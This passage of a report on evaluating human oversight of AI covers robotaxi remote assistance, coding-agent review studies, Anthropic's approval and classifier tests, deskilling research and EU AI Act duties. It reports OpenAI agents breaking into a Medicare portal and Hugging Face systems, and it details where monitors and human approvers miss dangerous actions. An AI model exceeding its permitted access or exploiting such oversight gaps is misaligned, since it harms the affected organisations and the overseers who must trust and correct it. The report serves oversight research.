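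California's Senate Bill 1246, signed on 30 September 2026, will require more reporting and regulate where remote drivers work and how they obtain licences. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). If "remote drivers" means only people who steer, the rules on location and licences will miss most of the work described here. A bill in Washington, DC, would let a regulator limit remote operators' hours and set the ratio of operators to vehicles (Rogers, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, 2026). Senator Markey has said he is preparing federal legislation on location, latency, qualifications and reporting, but Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) gives no detailed limits. Hours and licences are easy to inspect, but a company could comply with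 rules on both and its remote operators could still give wrong or late answers.

### The figures an outside evaluator would need

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle per hour, by city, including the busiest hour on record | How much demand the assistants must be able to handle |
| Share of requests that the car resolves before anyone answers | How much of that demand reaches a person |
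| Number of assistants on duty who can answer each type of request, and the time each answer takes | The real capacity for that type |
| Time from request to usable answer: the median, the slowest 1% and the longest | Whether help arrives in time, especially in an emergency |
| Share of wrong answers for each type of question, with wrong "Yes" and wrong "No" counted separately | How often assistants add errors, and how dangerous those errors are |
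| What the car would have done without the answer | Whether the assistant removed an error, added one or changed nothing |
| Share of wrong answers that the car rejected | Whether the promised safeguard works |
| Dangerous errors in which the car asked nothing | What remote assistance cannot catch |
| Minutes that waiting cars blocked traffic or emergency vehicles | Harm caused by slow answers |

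Independent reviewers could estimate the share of wrong answers by checking a random sample of logged requests. The sample would have to be large to measure rare but dangerous errors. For questions about school buses, for example, reviewers would need to find no mistakes in about 3,000 answers to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000.

Waymo could also plant errors safely, because it already trains assistants on recordings of real events. An evaluator could choose recordings in which the correct answer is certain, mix in buses with active and inactive signals, and present them at the pace of a normal shift. The test should include a simulated blackout, with hundreds of requests arriving within minutes, to find out whether assistants become less accurate when they know other cars are waiting.

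## Overseeing AI agents

Unlike a caseworker who reviews housing claims, the overseer of an AI agent often can't review decisions one at a time or before they take effect. A coding agent might read dozens of files, change a program and publish the result before anyone looks. Harm can also come from a combination of actions that each seem innocent, such as copying customer records into a folder and later making that folder public. The evaluator therefore has to check whole sequences of actions and determine whether the overseer saw the important ones early enough.

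Reading everything is seldom possible. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a person needs eight seconds to read each one:

Reading time = 400 × 8 / 60 ≈ 53 minutes

Reading one agent's actions at eight seconds each takes almost the whole hour. Two agents would need 107 minutes of reading every hour, so one person can't follow both, and someone in charge of ten could read about one action in nine. Eight seconds is also optimistic, because it is long enough to read a short command but not to open the files that the command would delete.

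It is also harder to say what a test result applies to when the system is an agent. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that an assessment should cover the model together with its harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions), the environment it acts in, and whoever delegates the work. An overseer might stop 90% of an agent's harmful actions when the agent is editing a practice copy of a program, but far fewer once it has the password to the live version.

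### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were among the first people to supervise agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and found four kinds of oversight work.

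Prior control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another left the default settings unchanged. In co-planning, developers draft a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they can test separately. Some write the few crucial lines of code themselves. Live monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary. The developers rarely did this, probably because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. One found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so it was easier to stop it and start again.

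The developers talked most about reviewing code after the agent had written it. One read and approved every line for serious projects, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing an agent's code takes longer than reviewing one's own. Asking for a correction can mean starting the review again, because the agent may also change other parts of the program.

Two of these four kinds of work happen before the agent does anything, so a detection rate doesn't count them. If a developer's instructions prevent nine errors out of ten, fewer are left to catch, and those may be the hardest to catch. An evaluator can measure the effect of this earlier work by running the same tasks with and without the developer's limits and counting the harmful actions the agent attempts in each case.

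Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers used in later review. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent when they knew little about the subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers agreed.

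The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a job that nobody could do exhaustively. That seems fair, but they did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Each one suggests a planted error that would help to find out:

- code that departs from a sensible plan
- code that passes its tests but does the wrong thing
- a harmful change that the agent's summary leaves out
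- a mistake that two agents both make

The interviews are self-reports from experienced people at well-funded companies about how they used the agents of mid-2025. Live monitoring probably matters more for agents that work unattended for hours.

### Code review after output doubled

Records from one medium-sized software company show what happened to later review as output grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it.

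*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company, from January 2024 to April 2026. The 564 developers who were active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes only part of this increase to AI. Its main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times the earlier level. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

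The number of reviewers grew by half while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers involved:

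| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People at the company were reviewing more code than ever, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

He et al. describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. A flat merge rate, like a low override rate, is weak evidence about the quality of review, because it could result either from careful reviewers checking good code or from reviewers approving everything.

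Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they reflect problems that somebody found after merging. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. But many defects stay hidden for a long time, so they don't lead to reverts until much later, if at all. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, and developers revert one in ten of those that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, they miss 20, and developers revert two. If reviewers then become careless and catch only 15, they miss 35, and developers revert three or four. If the company also makes 20 reverts per 1,000 changes for other reasons, its revert rate would rise only from 2.2% to about 2.4%, even though reviewers missed 75% more defects.

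He and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. The company could learn more by auditing a sample of merged changes, with extra checks on those that no person reviewed.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. The rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators"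 fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people produced with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Newcomers arguably need more scrutiny, since they are less likely to know what their changes might break.

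### Approving, automating and interrupting

The most detailed figures on how people supervise a running agent come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. They warrant some caution because Anthropic sells the product it is reporting on.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

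That is plausible, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* argues from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but they still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. According to Claude's own classification, people interrupted to correct the agent or add technical context in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. An interruption rate is therefore as hard to interpret as an override rate.

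The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. Driverless cars that ask for remote assistance have the same limitation.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. The contrast suggests that users give more thought to a plan than to a late command in a long series. But most single actions are safe, so approving nearly all of them could be correct, and people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

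Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and at some point replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

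The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They may have grown tired or become used to clicking "approve". People who click through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, in which case some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than changes in how each tester behaved.

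The testers were not working on their own projects, so the figure for developers at work may be higher than 13.6%. The comparison also lacks a false intervention rate, because Anthropic doesn't say what share of safe commands its classifier blocked in the experiment. Anthropic does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were justified.

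Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is in line with the experiment, though flagged sessions may not be typical, and a model graded the harm.

### The case that agents wear out their overseers

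In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the way companies design agents makes such lapses likely. As they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while approving each step and foreseeing its consequences. After many requests, they stop reading closely, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They then lose track of what the agent is doing, so they can't judge the next request properly even if they try. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to judge requests.

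Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make errors harder to notice. They do not show that this has happened.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user must authorise while a longer plan is under way. This explains why adapting would be harder, but doesn't show that it is impossible. Experienced Claude Code users who approve less and interrupt more may already be adapting. Much of the paper's evidence comes from older kinds of automation, interviews and self-reports. Planting errors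 for the same overseers over several months would test more directly whether supervising agents makes people worse at it.

The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the strongest version of its claim. It recommends letting the agent take routine actions within fixed limits, showing related changes together, and requiring an explicit check before a consequential step. Software can verify whatever needs no judgement. The overseer should not benefit from approval, and should take breaks and sometimes do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues would also track review times and plant errors, treating a missed error as a sign that the overseer needs a rest, though they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

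Anthropic's February data suggest that selective approval could be manageable. Claude judged 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million actions to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 400 actions an hour would take about three irreversible ones, which an overseer could review in about 15 minutes at five minutes each.

This depends on software picking the right three requests. Claude classified each action without seeing the whole sequence, and a reversible action can do harm before anybody reverses it. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment also allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those, so combining the two would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People with only three requests an hour to consider might do much better, or they might do worse because dangerous requests would still be rare and they would know that software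 had already checked everything else. The experiment did not test this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Measures suited to agents

Suppose a shop uses an agent to manage customer accounts. In one week the agent takes 16,000 actions, of which 200 are consequential, such as issuing refunds, deleting accounts and writing to customers. At 10:00 on Tuesday it starts refunding the wrong people. The overseer notices at 10:12 and pauses the agent at 10:15, but the bank keeps paying out refunds already in the queue until 10:30.

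| Measure | Definition | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Share seen in time | Share of consequential actions that an overseer examines before they take effect | 150 of 200, or 75% |
| Time to notice | Time from the first harmful action until someone able to respond recognises the problem | 12 minutes |
| Time to stop | Time from the first harmful action until the problem can do no further harm | 30 minutes |
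| Share reversible | Share of consequential actions whose effects the organisation can fully undo | 160 of 200, or 80% |

Time to notice and time to stop are the time to detect and the time to a safe stop from the earlier examples, applied to a sequence of actions. They matter more the faster the agent acts. At 400 actions an hour, this agent could take 100 more actions in the 15 minutes before the overseer paused it. Pausing the agent may not be enough, since it may have started other programs or left payments in a queue.

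The evaluator should define "consequential" before looking at the results, because the shop could otherwise raise the share of consequential actions seen in time by calling fewer actions consequential. Overseers may also approve actions without examining them, so the evaluator can plant errors to measure how many they catch. If overseers see 75% of consequential actions in time and catch 60% of the harmful ones they see, they stop about 45% of harmful actions before they take effect (0.75 × 0.60), provided that harmful actions are as likely to be seen in time as harmless ones.

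Whether an action is reversible often depends on how quickly somebody notices it. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted account only within that time. The evaluator should ask staff to restore some test accounts, since a backup that nobody has tried to use may not work. Some actions can't be undone at all. If the agent publishes customers' addresses, the shop can take the page down, but people may have already read it.

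The two shares also don't show how many actions were both irreversible and not seen in time, and these are the most dangerous cases. Of the shop's consequential actions, 50 were not seen in time and 40 were irreversible. Anywhere from zero to 40 could have been both, so the evaluator should report that number separately.

### Who noticed, and when

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. How long it took to detect each incident depends heavily on whose detection is counted.

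On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, whose staff saw the email the next day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives these dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

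The other incident affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents entered its live systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which implies that it detected the attack on about 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI began investigating a problem on its own systems on 19 July. It realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it contacted the company the next day.

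| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 19 June | 11 July |
| Affected organisation noticed | 11 September, after 84 days | About 11 July, within a day or so |
| OpenAI noticed | By 12 August, within 54 days | 20 July, after 9 days |

Hugging Face found the attack itself, while Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it. If an evaluator measured only how long it took for anyone to notice the Hugging Face attack, the result would be about a day, although OpenAI, which was running the agents, took nine. The nine days matter more for judging OpenAI's oversight, because an organisation can't rely on the victims of its agents to do its monitoring.

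The start and end of the measurement also need definitions. Dubach dates the first recovered action of the Hugging Face attack to 9 July, which would add two days to each figure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests a much earlier end point. According to Willison, for example, OpenAI responded on 4 July to an outage that its agents had caused on one of its own systems. If that counts as noticing, OpenAI noticed a problem a week before the agents reached Hugging Face. It seems best to record separately when the first warning sign appeared, when someone understood it, and when someone able to stop the harm found out.

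In the Medicare case, the step from understanding to telling the agency took at least 29 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date, so its total is a day longer than the Australian dates imply. The email then waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox that attracted hoaxes and was checked by staff once a day. An organisation can easily test this last step by sending itself a realistic warning and timing how long it takes to reach somebody who can act on it.

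## When a test result stops being valid

Suppose the city's caseworkers catch 80% of planted errors in March. By September, they have seen thousands more correct decisions, the software has had two updates, some colleagues have left, and the queue is longer. The city needs a reason to believe the March result still applies.

### Reliance grows with experience

People may check a system less as they get used to it being right. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared three kinds of chatbot help in a series of experiments: instructions only, answers only, and both. In a 2026 summary of this line of research, Spatola reports that people come to rely more on direct answers and, as a result, miss later errors. He adds that their ability to detect errors erodes most when questioning the system seems to take more effort than it is worth.

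His summary gives no effect sizes, so the city can't use it to estimate how far its 80% will fall. But it does suggest that the evaluator should plant errors after a long run of correct outputs as well as in an overseer's first week, when the overseer has not yet had time to become reliant on the system.

Overseers may not notice their own skills declining. *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* (Mansoor) describes a four-week experiment in which researchers quizzed 67 people on whether news headlines and images were real. According to MIT Media Lab, participants were 15% worse at identifying fake news without AI at the end than at the start, yet roughly a quarter felt they had improved.

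Noticing over-reliance may not be enough to stop it either. In a 12-week chess course that INSEAD Knowledge describes, some students could ask an AI for tips at any time, while others got tips only when the platform chose to give them. Those who could ask at any time improved by 30%, and the others by 64%. The students who could ask knew that they relied on the AI too much, but they kept using it more. They were learning chess, not overseeing an AI, so the study is only indirect evidence about caseworkers, but it is a reason not to accept a staff survey in place of a test.

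### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not others, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

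The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall, because there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors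 with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which could partly be chance, because an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Some of the evidence points the other way. More of the later patients were men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the rate. The rate also fell at all four centres. But Budzyń and his co-authors, replying to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), called their study hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. That seems right. The study gives good reason to check overseers for loss of skill, but it doesn't reliably predict how much skill a particular group will lose.

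The remedy depends on whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits, but a missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient in both cases. It is less clear how much harm the fall in detection did, because the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed and the study was too small to show an effect on cancer.

An evaluator who measures how well people work without AI may also get too low a baseline if they have already used AI for months. Before they had any AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After its introduction, they found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. The AI appeared to help when only the later rates were compared, but both were below the original rate. If possible, the city should test its caseworkers without the system before introducing it.

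### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel's lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
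|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The results are still compatible with a modest loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors.

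Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference from the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any skill they had lost might have returned. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to most overseers, who keep using the system.

But timing can't explain the results of a third study. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI. They found no decline in detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed much the same. Over three years, ordinary experience could have improved the doctors' skill enough to hide a loss caused by AI. The doctors were also not randomly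 assigned, and all worked at the same centre.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The colonoscopy research shows that unaided skill may fall within months or hold up for years, so an organisation has to measure it. All three studies tested whether doctors found growths without help, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes. An overseer needs to be able to work unaided to find what the AI has missed, but someone with that ability could still accept a false alarm.

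### Updates, staff changes and workload

Improving an AI model can make people worse at overseeing it. Dell'Acqua's central hypothesis, as summarised by Harvard's D3 Institute, is that people put in less effort as AI quality rises because checking seems less worthwhile. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's predictions looked confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so more confident predictions won't necessarily make people defer blindly. An update can also replace familiar errors with unfamiliar ones, which makes a test built from the old system's errors less relevant.

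A change to the interface can invalidate a test result even when the model stays the same. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an AI assistant with people who were checking facts. On the uncertain cases it analysed, showing only search results and the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's judgement was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Some other versions helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. An organisation that adds a prominent "AI verdict" to the overseer's screen could therefore change the detection rate.

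When staff leave, a team's detection rate can fall even if no individual gets worse. If ten caseworkers catch 80% of errors on average, and three who each catch 90% are replaced by people who each catch 60%, the average drops to 71%. New staff aren't always weaker, though. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones in every period, though they may have overestimated the polyps' size.

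When volume rises, reviewers have less time for each decision. A caseworker who spends seven hours a day on 100 claims has 4.2 minutes for each, and at 150 claims she has 2.8. A test done at 100 claims a day is weak evidence of how well she reviews at 150, especially if careful reading takes three minutes.

### Training and practice without AI

Some loss may be preventable. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who have AI may focus less on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They propose separate audits of performance with and without the AI, and regular practice with it switched off, which resembles Bainbridge's advice to let operators control a plant by hand for part of each shift. These proposals are sensible, but the letter does not test them.

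*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with medical decisions in which warning people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt those biases, but did not fully protect them. But in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one despite a warning, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a training session has worked. Rotating staff between review work and deciding claims unaided might preserve their skill. The city could test this by rotating a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and comparing the two groups' detection rates after six months.

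### When to retest

A retesting rule should specify in advance which changes make an earlier test result unreliable. The thresholds below are starting points, and an organisation where errors can kill people should set stricter ones.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Run it on a fixed set of past cases. If its errors or confidence scores change noticeably, retest with errors from the new version |
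| The interface changes what overseers see, or in what order | Compare the old and new screens before everyone switches |
| A fifth of the overseers have joined since the last test | Retest the team, and test each newcomer before they work alone |
| Volume per overseer exceeds the highest level in the test | Retest at the new volume or add staff |
| An audit sample finds a kind of error that the test left out | Add it to the test and retest |
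| The monthly check sounds an alarm | Investigate, then run a full test |
| A year has passed | Retest even if nothing seems to have changed |

The fixed set of past cases makes the rule practical, because some providers update their models every few weeks and few deployers could plant 400 errors after each update. The yearly test is meant to detect changes that leave no record, such as overseers' growing reliance on the system. It should include a session without AI if overseers may have to take over when the system fails.

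### A monthly alarm

Between full tests, a small routine check can catch a large decline. Suppose the city plants ten errors a month among its caseworkers' claims and sounds an alarm if they catch five or fewer. If p is the true detection rate and each error is independent of the others, the chance of an alarm is:

P(alarm) = Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k from 0 to 5

Here k is the number of errors caught, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of ten. The average wait for an alarm is 1 / P(alarm) months.

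| True detection rate | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 30 months |
| 70% | 15% | 7 months |
| 60% | 37% | 3 months |
| 50% | 62% | 1.6 months |

While the caseworkers still catch 80%, the alarm sounds falsely in about one month in 30. If their rate falls to 50%, the alarm sounds within two months on average and has only about a 5% chance of staying silent for three months in a row. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. If the caseworkers' rate fell by about a fifth, as the Polish doctors' rate did, it would drop from 80% to about 63%, and the alarm would take more than three months on average to sound.

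The city can also add up the results over six months, when it plants 60 errors, and could sound a second alarm if the caseworkers catch 43 or fewer. This alarm would sound about two-thirds of the time if the true catch rate had fallen to 70%, and about 8% of the time if it were still 80%. The monthly alarm would be slightly less likely to detect that fall within six months, and would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. The city can use both, because the monthly alarm catches a collapse early and the six-month total catches a slow decline. Okumura and colleagues used a more refined version of the same idea, cumulative sum analysis, which keeps a running total of how far results depart from the expected level.

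If 20 caseworkers share the ten errors, one person who stops catching anything lowers the team's rate from 80% to 76%, which raises the chance of an alarm to only 7% a month. Caseworkers could also avoid triggering the alarm by overriding more claims, so the city should check their false interventions too.

After an alarm, the city should first find out whether that month's errors were unusually hard to catch. It shouldn't rely on planting another ten errors, because caseworkers who now catch only 60% would pass that second check 63% of the time. A full test takes longer, so a second reviewer could check high-risk claims in the meantime.

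The city also needs to know why the caseworkers missed the errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes an exercise in which an investigator deliberately makes an AI system perform worse, to see whether users follow its advice on problems they would solve better alone. If caseworkers get similar claims right without AI but accept the same mistakes from the system, they are relying on it too much, and a different screen may help. If they get the claims wrong in both cases, they need training or better information.

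### What a one-off certificate can cover

A one-off certificate is better suited for a stop button than for overseers' detection rate, which can change even when the product doesn't. A test before launch is especially weak evidence of how well oversight will work years later, because the overseers haven't had time to become reliant on the system.

Some certificates may stay accurate, since two of the three colonoscopy studies found no significant decline and skill can improve with experience. But nobody can tell from a two-year-old certificate whether the overseers now catch 80% of errors or 50%. A certificate should therefore state the system version, staffing and volume that the test covered, and it should lapse when one of these leaves the tested range or when the routine checks stop. The city would need only 120 planted errors a year for the monthly check, so the effort of repeated testing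 is a weak argument for relying on a single test.

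## Judging whether a legal requirement is met

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum response time. An evaluator who finds that a city's caseworkers catch 60% of an AI system's errors still has to decide whether that satisfies the law and, if it doesn't, whether the city or the system's maker is at fault.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

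Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build in oversight measures, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a minimum number of staff. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, shows that this year's amendments did not change the wording.

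According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short if appeals take that long, because a deployer that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete the record of a decision just as an appeal shows that the decision was wrong.

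Some responsibilities can be left with neither the maker of a system nor the organisation that uses it. The maker of a painkiller pump might assume that a nurse is always a minute away but leave this out of the instructions. If the hospital then assigns one nurse to two wards at night, it has broken no instruction, and the maker can reply that Article 26 leaves staffing to the hospital. An evaluator should therefore check whether the instructions state the staffing and response time that oversight depends on.

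Deployers may also offer weak evidence, such as an organisation chart, which shows at most that somebody has the job of oversight. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, teams point to such a chart and assume it is enough.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

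| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

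The exemption for older systems covers a whole model, including copies not yet sold. If a company sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to new customers without meeting Article 14. Frequent updates may end the exemption, but companies and regulators will probably disagree about how much retraining counts as a significant change. A city that began using an AI system for housing claims in 2026 might have until August 2030 to comply.

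The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, and it can limit Article 14 in those cases.

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on what it is for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but lists only lighter duties for one that writes code.

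The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers must still choose competent overseers for high-risk systems, and an evaluator shouldn't accept a general AI course as proof of competence.

### Testing the five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the provider must enable overseers to have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

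| Ability | Checklist item | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Overseers have completed training on known limits | Overseers predict which cases the system will get wrong; the evaluator degrades a practice copy and times the first report |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The training covers automation bias | Overseers estimate how many errors they miss, and the evaluator compares this with a planted-error test |
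| Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains each score and warning | Overseers explain what real outputs mean and what they would do next |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | The software has an override function and the policy allows its use | The evaluator compares the errors that overseers recognise with those they override, and has them reverse a test decision |
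| Intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | A stop button exists and works | An unannounced drill measures the time until the system is in a safe state |
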